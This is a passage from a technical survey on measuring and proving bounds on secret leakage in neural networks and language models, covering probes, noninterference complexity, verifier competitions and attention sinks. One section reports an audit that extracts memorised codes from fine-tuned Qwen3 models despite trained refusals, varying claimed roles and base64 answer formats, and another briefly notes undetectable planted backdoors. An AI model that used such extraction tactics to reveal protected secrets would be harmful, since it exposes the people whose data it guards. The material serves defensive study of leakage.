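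*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) notes that a highly nonlinear encoding can contain a lot of information, little of it usable. Suppose two parts of a hidden state each hold a random bit, and the secret is 1 exactly when the bits differ. A linear predictor can do no better than chance, so the state gives it no usable information, but a small nonlinear network can read the secret perfectly. The paper also defines conditional usable information, which counts only what one variable adds to another. This could measure what a hidden state reveals beyond the visible text.

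Researchers usually estimate leakage with probes. Suppose the secret is one of four equally likely codes, so there are 2 bits of uncertainty. An analyst trains a probe to predict the code from the hidden states, and its average error on new prompts is 0.5 bits. Apart from sampling error, the states must then contain at least 1.5 bits about the code, because no predictor can extract information that isn't there. A better probe might find more. If the error is 2 bits, the lower bound is zero, but the states may still contain the whole code in a form that the probe can't decode. Probe results also don't show whether later layers use the information.

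An average can also hide a few complete leaks, as in Bultan's program A. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* gives a pointwise measure that scores each case separately, so an analyst can look for individual records that a probe reads with confidence. The score is negative when the predictor would have done better without the input.

### Following information through a network

A probe examines one place at a time. *Information Flow in Computational Systems* (2019) developed a way to trace information about a chosen message through a computation, with the brain as its main application. Venkatesh, Dutta and colleagues (2021), in *Can Information Flows Suggest Targets for Interventions in Neural Circuits?*, adapted it to artificial networks. They define the flow of information about a message M through a neuron as

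**F_M(neuron) = max over subsets A of its layer of I(M; neuron | A)**

The neuron's flow is the most that it can reveal about M to someone who already knows the values of some other neurons in the layer. The definition includes this prior knowledge to cover cases like the two random bits, where each bit alone reveals nothing about the secret but together they reveal it completely. To compare the neuron's outgoing connections, they multiply its flow by the size of each connection's weight, a step they call heuristic.

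Their experiments used networks that had learned from biased data. They measured flows of information about a protected attribute, such as race or gender, and separately about the correct label. The attribute and the label were both binary, so they could estimate the flows by training classifiers on the neurons' values. They then removed connections and found that removing those with larger flows about the protected attribute reduced bias in the output more. This is evidence that measurement can guide intervention, though an exact search over subsets of neurons would be impossible for a layer of 4,096.

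Venkatesh and colleagues also explain why the relationship can fail. A neuron may carry a great deal of information about M but have outgoing weights that are all zero, so removing it changes nothing. Another neuron may carry no information about M but control whether M gets through. Suppose a later neuron adds M, which is 0 or 1, to a gate value W and outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. The output reveals M when W is 0, but is always zero when W is below −1. Removing the gate can therefore start or stop the leak, but an analyst who ranked neurons by flow alone would overlook the gate because W is independent of M.

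### The missing upper bound

The main objection to these estimates is that they depend on the decoder the analyst tried. They can show that a network leaks at least a certain amount, but security usually requires an upper limit on leakage. An attacker may have a better probe, more data or a key to the encoding.

Supporters of usable information can reply that real attackers also have limited computing power, so what matters is how much they could extract. This helps only if V includes every method the attacker might use. Even then, training a probe may not find the best predictor in V, so the estimate may still be too low. A lower bound is more useful for rejecting a system, because if a probe recovers 1.5 bits of a two-bit code, the leak is at least that large regardless of what later probes find.

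Counting a program's possible outputs gives an upper bound on its leakage without a decoder. To check whether a function can return more than two values, Heusser and Malacaria call it on three secrets. They assume that the first two results differ and have a model checker search for a third that differs from both. If an exhaustive search finds none, the function leaks at most 1 bit. They applied this method to four known bugs in the Linux kernel and found leaks of at least 6 or 7 bits, in 92 seconds to 99 minutes. For three of the bugs, they also proved that the official patch removed the leak.

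Two runs of a program can refute noninterference, but refuting a limit of N outputs takes N + 1 runs, so a 10-bit limit requires 1,025 copies of the program. Yasuoka and Terauchi prove that no fixed number of runs is enough to refute a limit on Shannon leakage when secrets are equally likely. They also show that checking a leakage limit exactly, even for simple programs without loops, belongs to a class of problems that computer scientists believe is strictly harder than checking noninterference.

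Approximate model counting estimates how many solutions a logical formula has without listing them all, and Wurm cites earlier work that applied it to leakage in neural networks. If the formula describes a network and one of its outputs, the solutions are the secrets that could have produced that output. For example, if 1,024 secrets were equally likely and about 256 of them fit the output, the output revealed about 2 bits. The method doesn't depend on a probe, but it needs a formula for the network's whole computation, which is a serious obstacle for large models.

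Repeated trials can also produce an upper bound on leakage if the observer can see only a few possible outputs. *Statistical Estimation of Min-Entropy Leakage* (Chothia and Kawamoto, 2014) derives a confidence interval for the leakage from a sample of runs. This could work for a model that answers only yes or no about a small set of possible secrets. It won't work for free text, because even a ten-token answer has about 10⁵¹ possible values. The result also covers only the prompts tested.

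Another reply is to bound the channel instead of the decoder. *Quantifying information flow in interactive systems* describes a theorem that covers attackers with many different aims, including one who profits from a nearly correct guess at a salary. Whatever the attacker's aim, the leakage can't exceed the min-entropy capacity:

**capacity = log₂ Σ_o max_s P(o | s)**

For each output o, the formula takes the highest probability that any secret s gives it, then adds up these probabilities. The total can't exceed the number of possible outputs, but for an answer of 100 tokens, that limit still allows about 1,700 bits of leakage, which is enough to reveal a password. Calculating a tighter bound requires the model's output probabilities for every possible secret.

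Designers can reduce the maximum possible leakage by adding noise. Gligor describes "fuzzy time", which randomises the clock that programs read and reduced one computer system's performance by only 5% to 6%. Designers of a network could similarly add random noise to a hidden state. By Shannon's formula for Gaussian noise, each number then carries at most ½ log₂(1 + signal power / noise power) bits. If the noise is 100 times as powerful as the signal, a state of 4,096 numbers carries at most about 29 bits, whatever decoder the attacker uses. But noise that strong would probably ruin the model's answers. The designers would also have to cap the signal's power, so that training couldn't amplify it, and make sure that the secret had no other route, such as cache entries without noise.

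## Can independence be proved for a trained network?

A proof from the architecture covers every set of weights, but it works only where no path leads from the secret to the output. An experiment tests the network's trained weights, but only on the inputs someone tries. A third option would be to prove, for the trained weights, that no permitted change to the secret alters the output. Researchers who think such proofs are out of reach have a good reason to build isolation into the network, while those who expect them to become practical can treat today's experiments as a step towards them.

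### Comparing two copies

Wurm turns the question into one that verification researchers had already studied. Suppose a network N reads a public input x and a secret s. Make two copies that both receive x and two candidate secrets, s and s′:

```
N1(x, s, s′) = N(x, s)
N2(x, s, s′) = N(x, s′)
```

Suppose two copies of a network N receive the same public input and the same two secrets, and each copy ignores a different secret. N satisfies noninterference exactly when the copies agree on every input, so any program that can decide whether two networks are equivalent can also decide noninterference. This construction is called self-composition, and hardware engineers also use it to check circuit designs, as *SLED-IFV* (2026) explains.

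Wurm's main result on noninterference concerns ReLU networks. A ReLU unit is on when its input is positive, and it then outputs that input unchanged. Otherwise it outputs zero. Once an analyst fixes which units are on, the network is a linear formula that linear programming can check quickly. Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, shows that questions of this kind are decidable, meaning that some procedure always ends with the right answer. But 100 units have up to 2¹⁰⁰ on-off combinations, and the procedure may have to work through a large share of them.

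Wurm proves that deciding noninterference for ReLU networks is co-NP-complete. A problem in co-NP has short evidence for every "no" answer. Here the evidence is two inputs that have the same public part but produce different outputs, which anyone can confirm by running the network on both. Nobody knows of equally short evidence for every "yes" answer. "Complete" means that the problem is at least as hard as any other in co-NP, so a method that was fast on every network would give fast methods for all those problems. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists.

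To prove completeness, Wurm translates logical puzzles into networks. A puzzle has some true-or-false variables and m clauses, such as "a is true, or b is false, or c is true". Proving that no assignment satisfies every clause is a standard co-NP-complete problem. The network takes one number for each variable and works in three steps:

1. For each variable, a few units detect whether the input is nearer to 1 (true) or to 0 (false).
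2. For each clause, two more units produce 1 if any of its conditions holds and 0 if none does.
3. The last units add up the satisfied clauses, subtract m − 1 and apply ReLU.

The output is 1 if all m clauses hold and 0 if any fails. In-between inputs such as 0.7 never score higher than the true-or-false values they round to. If every input is secret, noninterference requires the same output for all inputs. When the puzzle has no solution, the output is always 0, so the network satisfies noninterference. When it has a solution, the output is 1 there and 0 for some other input, so the network violates noninterference. A puzzle with 100 variables and 400 clauses needs only about 1,200 units, although it has 2¹⁰⁰ possible assignments.

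Unlike a ReLU network, a transformer multiplies queries by keys and takes exponentials in its attention layers, which is unlikely to make the check easier. Wurm points out that with S-shaped activations the problem becomes at least as hard as proving that a system of polynomial equations has no real solution.

### A dependence that sampling misses

A network with two ReLU units is enough to show how the methods differ. Let x be a public number that is never negative, let s be a secret number, and let the output be

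**y = ReLU(x + s) − ReLU(s)**

If s is zero or positive, both units pass on their inputs and the secret cancels out, so y = (x + s) − s = x. If s is negative, the second unit outputs zero, and y is the larger of x + s and zero. For example, when x = 1, changing s from 0 to −1 changes y from 1 to 0.

| Method | If s can be any number | If s is never negative |
|---|---|---|
| Label tracking | y may depend on s | y may depend on s |
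| Sampling non-negative values of s | No difference found | No difference found |
| Exact check | y depends on s, for example at x = 1 | y does not depend on s |

Label tracking raises a false alarm in the second column because it ignores the cancellation. Testing a million non-negative secrets would give the same output every time, which is misleading if negative secrets can occur. The exact check is right in both columns, but only because someone has specified which secrets are possible. If a company wrongly assumes that s is never negative, the check will return a valid proof about the wrong set of inputs.

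The proof also assumes exact arithmetic. In the common 32-bit number format, 100,000,000 + 1 rounds back to 100,000,000. With x = 1 and s = 100,000,000, a computer using that format calculates y as 0 instead of 1, so the output depends on the secret, although it wouldn't in exact arithmetic. A proof about a deployed network has to cover this rounding. Wurm cites work showing that verification with such arithmetic can belong to a class of problems that computer scientists believe is even harder.

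### Tolerating small effects

Even a fast exact check would have limited use, since Wurm expects almost any trained network to fail it by a trivial margin. Wurm's alternative, output indistinguishability, compares two groups of inputs, such as records with and without a protected attribute. For every input in either group, the other group must contain an input whose output is within a distance δ of the first input's output.

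Output indistinguishability is harder to check than noninterference because a failure has no short evidence that anyone can confirm. Two inputs are enough to refute noninterference, whereas refuting output indistinguishability requires finding one input and showing that no input in the other group produces an output close to it, which is itself a hard search. Wurm places the problem one level higher in the polynomial hierarchy, a standard ranking of problems by difficulty, and conjectures that it is among the hardest at that level.

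The extra difficulty comes from comparing groups, however, and not from the tolerance. Consider a simpler condition on pairs:

**for every public x and all secrets s and s′: |N(x, s) − N(x, s′)| ≤ δ**

Allowing a tolerance δ does not by itself move the problem above co-NP. Two runs are still enough to refute independence, so the problem stays in co-NP by Wurm's general lemma. It is also co-NP-complete, because the puzzle network's outputs differ by 1 whenever the puzzle has a solution, and δ can be set to one half.

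The condition on pairs also catches leaks that the comparison of groups misses. Suppose the secret s is either 0 or 1, x lies between 0 and 1, and the output is the distance between them. The output is then x when s is 0 and 1 − x when s is 1. Both groups of outputs cover the range from 0 to 1, so they are indistinguishable by Wurm's definition even with δ = 0. But someone who knows that x is 0.2 will see either 0.2 or 0.8 and learn the secret. Wurm's definition also ignores how often each output occurs, a weakness that Clarkson and Schneider's example exposed in comparisons of possible outputs.

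Wurm lists as an open problem whether some condition is both meaningful for trained models and no harder to check than exact noninterference. The condition on pairs is a natural candidate, but δ has to be very small if the observer sees a lot of output, because slight changes in probability add up. Bollig gives a version without δ for an observer who sees only the final decision. If two loan applicants differ only in sensitive features such as gender, the network must give its highest score to the same decision for both, though the scores may differ.

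### Ruling out leaks in language models

A language model's prompts have a maximum length, so the number of possible prompts is finite. Feng and Stiller (2026) study how hard it is to prove that none of them extracts protected content in *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage*. They fix a set of prompts, a rule for choosing output tokens, and a judge that decides whether an output counts as a leak. Non-leakage in this sense is weaker than noninterference because the judge checks only whether the protected content appears in the output. For example, a model would pass if it never printed a password but refused more politely whenever a user guessed it correctly.

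| Task, for models in general | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| Confirm that a given run leaks | Fast |
| Decide whether any prompt leaks | NP-complete |
| Certify that no prompt leaks, without random choices | co-NP-complete |
| Certify that no prompt's chance of leaking exceeds a fixed limit | co-NP^PP-complete |

NP, the counterpart of co-NP, contains the problems where every yes answer has short evidence. An attacker can therefore prove that an attack works by showing one prompt, but a defender generally has no comparably short proof of safety.

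The last row covers models that pick tokens at random. For these models, even a single prompt can be hard to assess, because the auditor has to add up the probabilities of all continuations that leak, and there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible continuations of 100 tokens with two options per token. PP is a class of problems that involve this kind of counting, and certification combines the counting with a search over all prompts.

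If the only random step is one final draw from a table of probabilities, the auditor can add up the table's leaking entries, and certification is again in co-NP. Ordinary text generation is different because each sampled token becomes part of the input to the next pass. Feng and Stiller construct a transformer decoder that samples in the usual way, and certifying it still has the full counting difficulty. If a margin separated every prompt from the limit, an auditor could test any one prompt by running it repeatedly, with a small chance of error, but would still have to search for the worst prompt.

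### One global head or two global layers

Some restricted attention models are much easier to certify. Suppose a single attention head reads the whole prompt, and the model prints a forbidden token if the head's result is high enough. The token at position i has a positive weight bᵢ and a value vᵢ, and the head computes their weighted average. The model prints the forbidden token if

**β + (Σ bᵢvᵢ) / (Σ bᵢ) > 0**

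for some constant β. Multiplying by the total weight, which is positive, gives an equivalent test:

**Σ bᵢ(vᵢ + β) > 0**

Each position now adds its own term to the total. If the head's query is fixed and the attacker can choose each token separately, the worst prompt has the token with the largest term at each position. With 1,000 positions and 50 permitted tokens, finding it takes 50,000 evaluations instead of searching 50¹⁰⁰⁰ prompts. If its total is zero or less, no prompt leaks.

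Feng and Stiller extend this to models with earlier layers that look only at short windows of text. Each term then depends on a few neighbouring tokens, and a method called dynamic programming keeps overlapping windows consistent. With L local layers, each reading w tokens, a term can depend on at most

**R = 1 + L(w − 1)**

tokens. Two layers with windows of three tokens give R = 5. For a fixed vocabulary, certification takes polynomial time as long as R grows no faster than the logarithm of the prompt's length. The vocabulary matters a great deal in practice. With two symbols there are 32 possible windows of five, but with 128,000 tokens there are about 3 × 10²⁵, far too many to list.

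The method fails with two global layers. The first layer lets the value at every position depend on the whole prompt, so the method can no longer maximise the terms one window at a time. Feng and Stiller use this dependence to encode MAX-CUT, the problem of splitting a graph's points into two groups with as many connections as possible between them. Certification becomes co-NP-complete even with one head per layer, and the result doesn't depend on extremely fine differences between scores.

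Most language models have dozens of layers that can read the whole prompt, so they fall outside the easy class. A designer could use only local layers and one global head, but the proof would also require a tiny vocabulary and a yes-or-no output. Such a model might work better as a narrow filter than for general conversation.

### What partial audits miss

Feng and Stiller also measured how often a limited search overlooks a leak. They fine-tuned two Qwen3 models, with 8 and 32 billion parameters, to memorise fictitious 16-character codes and then to refuse requests for them. Eight codes in each of six model versions gave 48 cases. For each case they ran 4,096 prompts, covering every combination of eight options for each of four features, such as the role the user claims and the form of answer requested. The models always chose the most likely next token. An answer counted as a leak if it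 contained the full code, either directly or encoded in base64.

With one prompt run at a time, 30 of the 48 cases had at least one leaking prompt. An auditor who tried only 256 of the 4,096 prompts, chosen at random, would miss every leak in an expected 41.06% of those 30 cases, or about 12. Most of these misses come from 13 cases in which no more than seven prompts leaked. If only one prompt leaks, the auditor will miss it 93.75% of the time with 256 prompts, and would need to try 3,892 for a 95% chance of finding it.

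A method that favoured prompts sharing features with earlier leaking prompts found about 28% of the leaking prompts within 256 tries, compared with 6% for random selection. It still missed every leak in about 43% of cases, because it has no leaking prompts to work from until it finds the first one. If 256 random prompts produce no leak, the auditor can be 95% confident that no more than 46 of the 4,096 prompts leak, but a single leaking prompt is enough to expose a password.

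Running all 4,096 prompts amounts to a proof, but only for those prompts, that judge and that way of running the model. When Feng and Stiller processed the prompts in batches of eight, the verdict changed in one of the 48 cases, raising the number that leaked from 30 to 31. The batched and single-prompt runs disagreed on 342 of the 2,658 individual prompts that leaked under either method. Repeating the single-prompt runs in the same order reproduced every output, so random variation is unlikely to be the cause, but differences in how the hardware rounds its calculations may be. A separate search that generated its own prompts also extracted the code in one case where the single-prompt runs had shown no leak.

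### Worst cases and trained networks

If the usual belief about these complexity classes is right, co-NP-completeness rules out a method that is fast on every network. A verifier may still be fast on most networks in use, since the networks that people train may be unlike those built from logical puzzles. Wurm cites a proof by Soltanalian that adding random noise to every weight doesn't make exact ReLU verification easy, so the hard cases don't depend on a few precisely chosen numbers. But training differs from adding random noise, so the proof doesn't establish how hard trained networks usually are to verify.

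The reply is weaker when an adversary supplies the weights, because under standard cryptographic assumptions they can plant a backdoor that no efficient test can find.

For networks trained in good faith, the best evidence comes from running verifiers on them. Hadad and colleagues note that verifiers could solve ReLU networks exactly but usually use approximate bounds to save time. The two-unit network shows why the type of bound matters. Suppose x = 1 and s lies between 0 and 1. Then ReLU(1 + s) lies between 1 and 2, and ReLU(s) lies between 0 and 1. A verifier that keeps only these ranges computes that y lies between 0 and 2, so it can't show that y is constant. One that keeps linear expressions gets y = (1 + s) − s = 1. If s can also be negative, the verifier first encloses ReLU(s) between two straight lines. If the resulting bounds are too loose, it splits the problem at s = 0 and treats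 each half separately, a method called branch and bound.

Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, compared 13 verification tools. The main track had 3,373 questions, most of them about whether a small change to an input could alter a network's decision. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The runner-up, which two developers built in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, settled 3,108. Three tools answered all 186 questions about a set of small networks for aircraft collision avoidance within about two minutes each. Some of those questions had originally taken days or never finished.

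These results are strong evidence against the claim that exact verification is hopeless for trained networks. They don't show how often it succeeds on typical networks, because researchers proposed the benchmarks and the competing teams voted on which to include. α,β-CROWN settled 38 of 60 questions in a set whose designer had deliberately included difficult ones. The questions concerned networks trained in a way meant to make such proofs easier.

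Verification is much further behind for transformers. The competition's benchmark for vision transformers uses two networks with about 70,000 parameters and two or three layers, whose designers simplified them to make verification feasible. An 8-billion-parameter language model is about 100,000 times larger. *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (Shi, Jin and colleagues, 2024) developed the part of α,β-CROWN that splits operations other than ReLU, including the multiplications in attention. The tests used vision transformers with one or two layers and excluded questions that were very easy or had a known counterexample. α,β-CROWN proved 242 of the remaining 300, compared with 22 without splitting.

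Those proofs allowed each pixel to change by at most 1/255 of its range. That region, like the certified neighbourhoods around a prompt, is far too small to contain a different password. A network with a handful of numerical inputs is more promising, since a verifier may be able to cover the secret's full range.

Noninterference also requires the verifier to reason about two runs at once. Until 2026, the competition's standard format couldn't express properties that involve several runs of the same network, so users had to build the doubled network themselves. Ladner and colleagues report that the 2026 competition adopted a new version of the format that can express them. Bounding each copy separately loses information, which is also why separate ranges failed in the two-unit example. *SLED-IFV* reports a similar difficulty in hardware, where some proofs stall until the tool establishes how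 the two copies stay aligned.

A verifier can also be wrong. The fourth-placed tool in the competition gave 94 answers that were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample, and the winner gave one such answer. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network, but they have to trust the tool when it reports that none exists and gives no proof. Ladner and colleagues describe a longer-term goal of requiring tools to output a proof in such cases.

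### Evidence that would settle it

A useful experiment would train small transformers on a realistic task with a secret field in the prompt, with few enough prompts and secrets that researchers could establish the right answers by running every combination. They could then give a verifier the condition on pairs and record how often it reached a verdict, and how long it took, as they added layers. If the time grew slowly for trained models and rose sharply only for networks built from puzzles, the worst-case theorems would matter little in practice. If verifiers stalled on trained models with three or four layers, the case for building isolation into the network would be much stronger.

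Training can make the proofs easier. Shi, Jin and colleagues trained their transformers to resist small changes, because verification otherwise works only for much smaller changes. A developer could train a model on pairs of prompts that differ only in the secret, penalise differences in its output, and then use a verifier to bound the secret's remaining effect.

The architecture can also leave less to verify. A mask could let one small module read a company's salaries and give the rest of the model only that module's output. A verifier might then be able to prove that the module releases only the average, which the mask can't ensure. It would check that any two payrolls with the same average produce the same output, within a small tolerance. The average is a linear function of the salaries, so for a ReLU module this is a two-copy check of the kind Wurm describes, and current tools can sometimes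 handle a network that small.

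## Do sink and register tokens carry information?

The most common attention sink is the start token. Many language models begin every text with the same one, and later positions give it a large share of their attention. In a model with a causal mask, this token can't store anything about the prompt, so nobody needs a verifier to check it.

### What the mask settles

The proof is a special case of the induction for the causal mask. The first position can attend only to itself, so its attention weight on itself is always 1, and each head returns that position's own value. Zhu, Zare Zade and colleagues (2026) write this as O₀ = V₀ in *BOS Summary*, counting positions from zero. The MLP then works on that position alone. If every prompt starts with the same token, that token's residual stream, keys and values are therefore the same for every prompt at every layer. The argument also covers a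 longer fixed opening, such as a start token followed by unchanging system instructions.

The guarantee holds only if the first token is fixed. According to *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?* (2026), Qwen models don't add a start token automatically, so their first token may be a word of the prompt. Its state then depends on that word but on nothing after it. The surrounding software can also break the guarantee. If it computes one quantisation scale for the whole prompt, an extreme value at a later position changes how it rounds the first token's numbers.

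The proof doesn't cover sinks that come after some of the prompt. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) found that two tokens in Mistral 7B, the start token and the first newline, had states in an early layer that were hundreds of times larger than the median. A newline usually follows some text, so its state can hold information about that text. The same is true of punctuation, the markers that a chat template adds after a user's message, and register tokens placed after the prompt. A register placed before the prompt, like the start token, can't hold information about the prompt. Vision transformers usually have no causal mask, so any of their tokens can store information about the whole image.

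Even a constant sink can affect what a head passes on. Let a be the weight that a position gives to the sink, v the sink's value, and c the weighted average of the other tokens' values:

**head output = a·v + (1 − a)·c**

Suppose v is 0 and c is 5. If one prompt leads the head to put 90% of its attention on the sink, the output is 0.5, and if another leads it to put 50% there, the output is 2.5. The sink's value is the same in both cases, but its share of the attention depends on the current position's query and the other tokens' keys, both of which can depend on a secret. The sink therefore affects how much information from other tokens reaches the output, without adding to the set of tokens that can influence it.

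An observer who sees attention weights can learn something from how much attention the sinks receive. *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* describes a detector of false statements that uses only this attention, and reports state-of-the-art results. The classifier relied mostly on sinks with large value vectors, which suggests that the useful signal does not come only from attention that has little effect on the output.

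### Somewhere to put unneeded attention

A head's attention weights have to add up to one, even if no earlier token is useful. According to the oldest explanation of sinks, the head puts the surplus on a token whose value is close to zero, which adds almost nothing to the residual stream. Rizwan, Abdus Salam and Uddin (2026), in *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, recount how Xiao and colleagues discovered the effect. Discarding a text's first cache entries harmed the model's performance, but keeping just four of them prevented the harm. Rizwan and colleagues also cite a 15-billion-parameter model that gave the first token 46.7% of its attention on average, and 83% in one layer.

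*When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) explains how the first token attracts so much attention. Its hidden state is unusually large, but its keys and values are unusually small. The keys still get high match scores because they point in nearly the same direction as the queries, so they act in effect as a constant bias.

A head that wants to add nothing needs a sink with a small value, as Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) prove in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*. Suppose a head gives the sink at least 1 − ε of its attention, its output is no longer than δ, and no token's value is longer than V. Then

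**length of the sink's value ≤ (δ + εV) / (1 − ε)**

If a head puts 95% of its attention on the sink, its output is no longer than 0.1, and the other tokens' value vectors are no longer than 5, then the sink's value vector can be no longer than about 0.37. In every run, a single head trained to output nothing for some tokens and copy the rest learned to use a sink with a value near zero.

An experiment by Rizwan and colleagues supports the idea of surplus attention. They trained transformers of about a million parameters to look up a value in a text. Models that were also trained to make a prediction at every position put 31.6% of their attention on the first token. Models trained only on the final answer put 4.9% there and were about as accurate. Presumably, training produces less of a sink when most of a head's outputs don't matter. However, the first group's share ranged from 8.9% to 45.5%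 across three training runs. That group's accuracy was also only 32%, and a model could score 25% by repeating any of the values in the text.

*Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?* used probes to test whether sinks gather content. In three models, probes at the positions that received the most attention predicted the text's topic no better than chance. Probe accuracy was 22% at a position in Qwen2.5-3B with an attention score of 0.99, and 42% at a position in Mistral 7B with a score of 0.004. The causal mask already guarantees chance-level accuracy for a fixed token in first position, which cannot read the rest of the text, so this evidence is weaker than it looks. The paper also moved the start token to position 8 in Llama and Mistral models, and the sink moved with it. At position 8, the token can read the tokens before it, so an experiment is needed to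 show whether it stores information about them.

### Tagging tokens and suppressing weak signals

Zhang, Khan and Papyan (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Outlier Features*, propose a mechanism they call "catch, tag, release". Several tokens attend to the same sink, the head adds the sink's value to each of them, and later layers use this shared mark to recognise the group. In the language model Phi-3 Medium, they found a layer 3 head with two sinks. Its outputs clustered by which sink each token had attended to, and similar clusters were still visible in layer 17.

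They prove that a two-layer transformer can use this mechanism to average the numbers after a separator. Take the sequence 4, 9, SEP, 2, 6, where the right answer is 4:

1. Each number starts with a tag of −1. The separator has a very large match score with the numbers after it, so 2 and 6 give it almost all their attention.
2. The head adds a very large positive tag to 2 and 6. The causal mask stops 4 and 9 from reading the separator, so they don't receive this tag.
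3. In the second layer, the last position attends equally to the tokens with large tags and ignores the others. It averages 2 and 6 to get 4.

The separator, which is the sink, holds no information about any of the numbers, and its initial vector is the same in every sequence. But the tags record which numbers come after it, so they would reveal the separator's position if that were the secret.

For trained models, the evidence that later layers need these tags is indirect. Zhang, Khan and Papyan compared ways of removing half of Phi-3's weights. The model benefited more from worked examples in the prompt when the pruning method preserved the sinks than when either of two other methods removed some of them. The methods also differ in other ways, so sinks may not explain the gap.

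The final version of *Attention Sinks* distinguishes the first token, which doesn't depend on the prompt, from punctuation sinks, which do. It reports that probes could detect from the tags whether a statement was true. A full stop can attend to the whole statement before it, so its value could carry information about the statement's truth to every later token that attends to it. That would be stored information in the ordinary sense, although a probe can't show whether the model uses it. Zhang, Khan and Papyan think the older explanation is right for the first token and theirs applies to sinks later in the text, in which case the two accounts hardly conflict.

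Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, propose that sinks cancel weak signals. They measure how much each token contributes to a head's output as

**contribution = attention weight × (length of value / length of output) × cos(angle between value and output)**

The contributions add up to one, and a negative contribution means the token opposes the output. For example, suppose a head puts 80% of its attention on a sink with value −1 and 20% on a word with value 9. The output is −0.8 + 1.8 = 1, so the sink contributes −0.8 and the word 1.8. If the sink instead receives 90% of the attention and the word 10%, the sink cancels the word completely and the output is −0.9 + 0.9 = 0.

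Cunningham and Muça Cirone found that the first token's values tend to point away from those of other tokens, which fits the theory that sinks suppress weak signals. They also removed tokens in four language models and found that their measure predicted the damage better than attention weights did. But the main tests left sinks in place, because deleting them harms models so much that it would have confounded the comparison. The tests therefore support the measure more than the theory. A fixed sink that suppresses weak signals would still contain no information about the prompt, but removing it could let those signals through.

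*On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* (Yoo, Jang and Chung, 2026) also found that sinks do more than switch heads off. It studied models that process video, audio and text together. Removing one head that gave sinks about 76% of its attention improved the overall result by 1.36 points, while removing another with a 78% share lowered it by 3.91. Setting the largest number in each sink's key to zero largely eliminated the sinks, and accuracy fell from 54% to 49% in one model and from 52% to 38% in another. These drops show that the models depended on their sinks, but not that the sinks carried information about the input, because a model can also depend on a value that is the same for every input.

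### Sinks that form in the middle layers

Some tokens become sinks only partway through the network. Wong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks*, studied long chains of reasoning in DeepSeek-14B. Tokens at positions 1120, 2768 and 9530 behaved normally until layer 22, where the MLP turned them into sinks. Their hidden states then became far larger than normal and pointed in nearly the same direction as the start token's state. These secondary sinks last for between 2 and 22 layers and tend to appear where the start token receives the smallest share of attention. Wong and colleagues also found them in several families of Qwen models, but not in CodeLlama.

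A sink at position 9530 can read thousands of earlier tokens, so the mask doesn't prevent it from storing content. Its resemblance to the start token doesn't prevent this either. Wong and colleagues count a token as a sink if the cosine between its state and the start token's is above 0.95. At exactly 0.95, the part of its state perpendicular to the start token's has 31% of the state's length, since √(1 − 0.95²) ≈ 0.31. Many sinks match the start token more closely, which leaves less room for content.

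The positions of the sinks may carry information. Most sinks are words or symbols with little meaning, but only some such tokens become sinks. Wong and colleagues could already distinguish these from the rest by layer 19, so something in the earlier layers must separate them. The researchers don't know how secondary sinks affect the text a model writes, so nobody can yet say whether this information reaches the output.

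### Registers in image models

Register tokens come from research on vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and treat each patch as a token. Darcet and colleagues found that some patches developed unusually large states and seemed to hold information about the whole image. They added extra tokens, called registers, to hold this information instead, which produced cleaner attention maps.

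Fesser and colleagues tested what such sinks do in DINOv2, a family of vision transformers. In early and middle layers of the largest model, many sinks had value vectors less than a fifth of the normal length, as the surplus-attention account predicts. Deeper layers contained sinks with value vectors of normal length. These sinks, which Fesser and colleagues call broadcast sinks, added nearly the same vector to every token.

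They then changed the sinks' values and measured the effect on the final states of the patches. Setting the small values to zero made little difference, but replacing them with ordinary values disrupted the model. Removing the broadcast sinks' contribution had a clear effect. Replacing a broadcast sink's value with another sink's did much less harm than replacing it with an ordinary token's, so part of what these sinks broadcast may be common to all of them. In a version of DINOv2 with registers, the registers took over most of the attention that sinks had received. Most registers had small values and a smaller group broadcast, so both kinds of sink had moved to the registers.

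Image generators provide a clearer case of storage. Diffusion transformers create a picture by gradually removing noise, and many let text tokens and image tokens attend to each other freely. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen-Image, which surrounds each prompt with chat-template markers, in *Text Template Tokens Are Implicit Semantic Registers in Diffusion Transformers*. Five of these markers remain after the prompt. For the prompt "An apple", the image tokens gave the five markers 23% of their attention and the prompt's words 2%.

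The markers contain very little about the prompt when they enter the generator. Li and colleagues replaced them with an average over 100 other prompts, and the typical picture hardly changed, with a median similarity of 0.99 to the original. Inside the generator, they blocked different routes to the markers:

- When the markers couldn't read the prompt's words, the apple remained.
- When they couldn't read the image tokens, the apple disappeared once the block covered the first two layers.

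Li and colleagues conclude that the information goes from the words to the image tokens, then to the markers, and back to the image tokens in later layers. An analyst who cut only the direct link from the words to the markers would have missed this route, because deleting one arrow from an attention mask doesn't isolate two positions. Examining the markers only as they entered would have made them seem nearly empty.

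The blocking test could disrupt the generator even if the markers store nothing, because markers that can't read the image tokens have to put their attention somewhere else. Li and colleagues also copied attention heads from a run on "A banana" into the run on "An apple", starting with the heads that paid least attention to the prompt's words. Copying about 18% of the heads was enough to produce a banana. But some of those heads connect parts of the image to each other, so this doesn't isolate the markers. A more direct test would copy only the markers' states from the banana run.

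### Writing the prompt into the first token

Since later positions keep attending to the start token, some researchers have tried to give it useful content. *SinkTrack* (Liu, Chen and Wang, 2026) first replaced the token's value in the KV cache with an average of the prompt's vectors. The models then produced meaningless text, which fits the view that heads rely on this value being small and constant. Blending a little of the average into the start token's hidden state worked better. In the final method, the start token attends to the prompt in a separate step in every fifth layer, while the other tokens are processed as usual.

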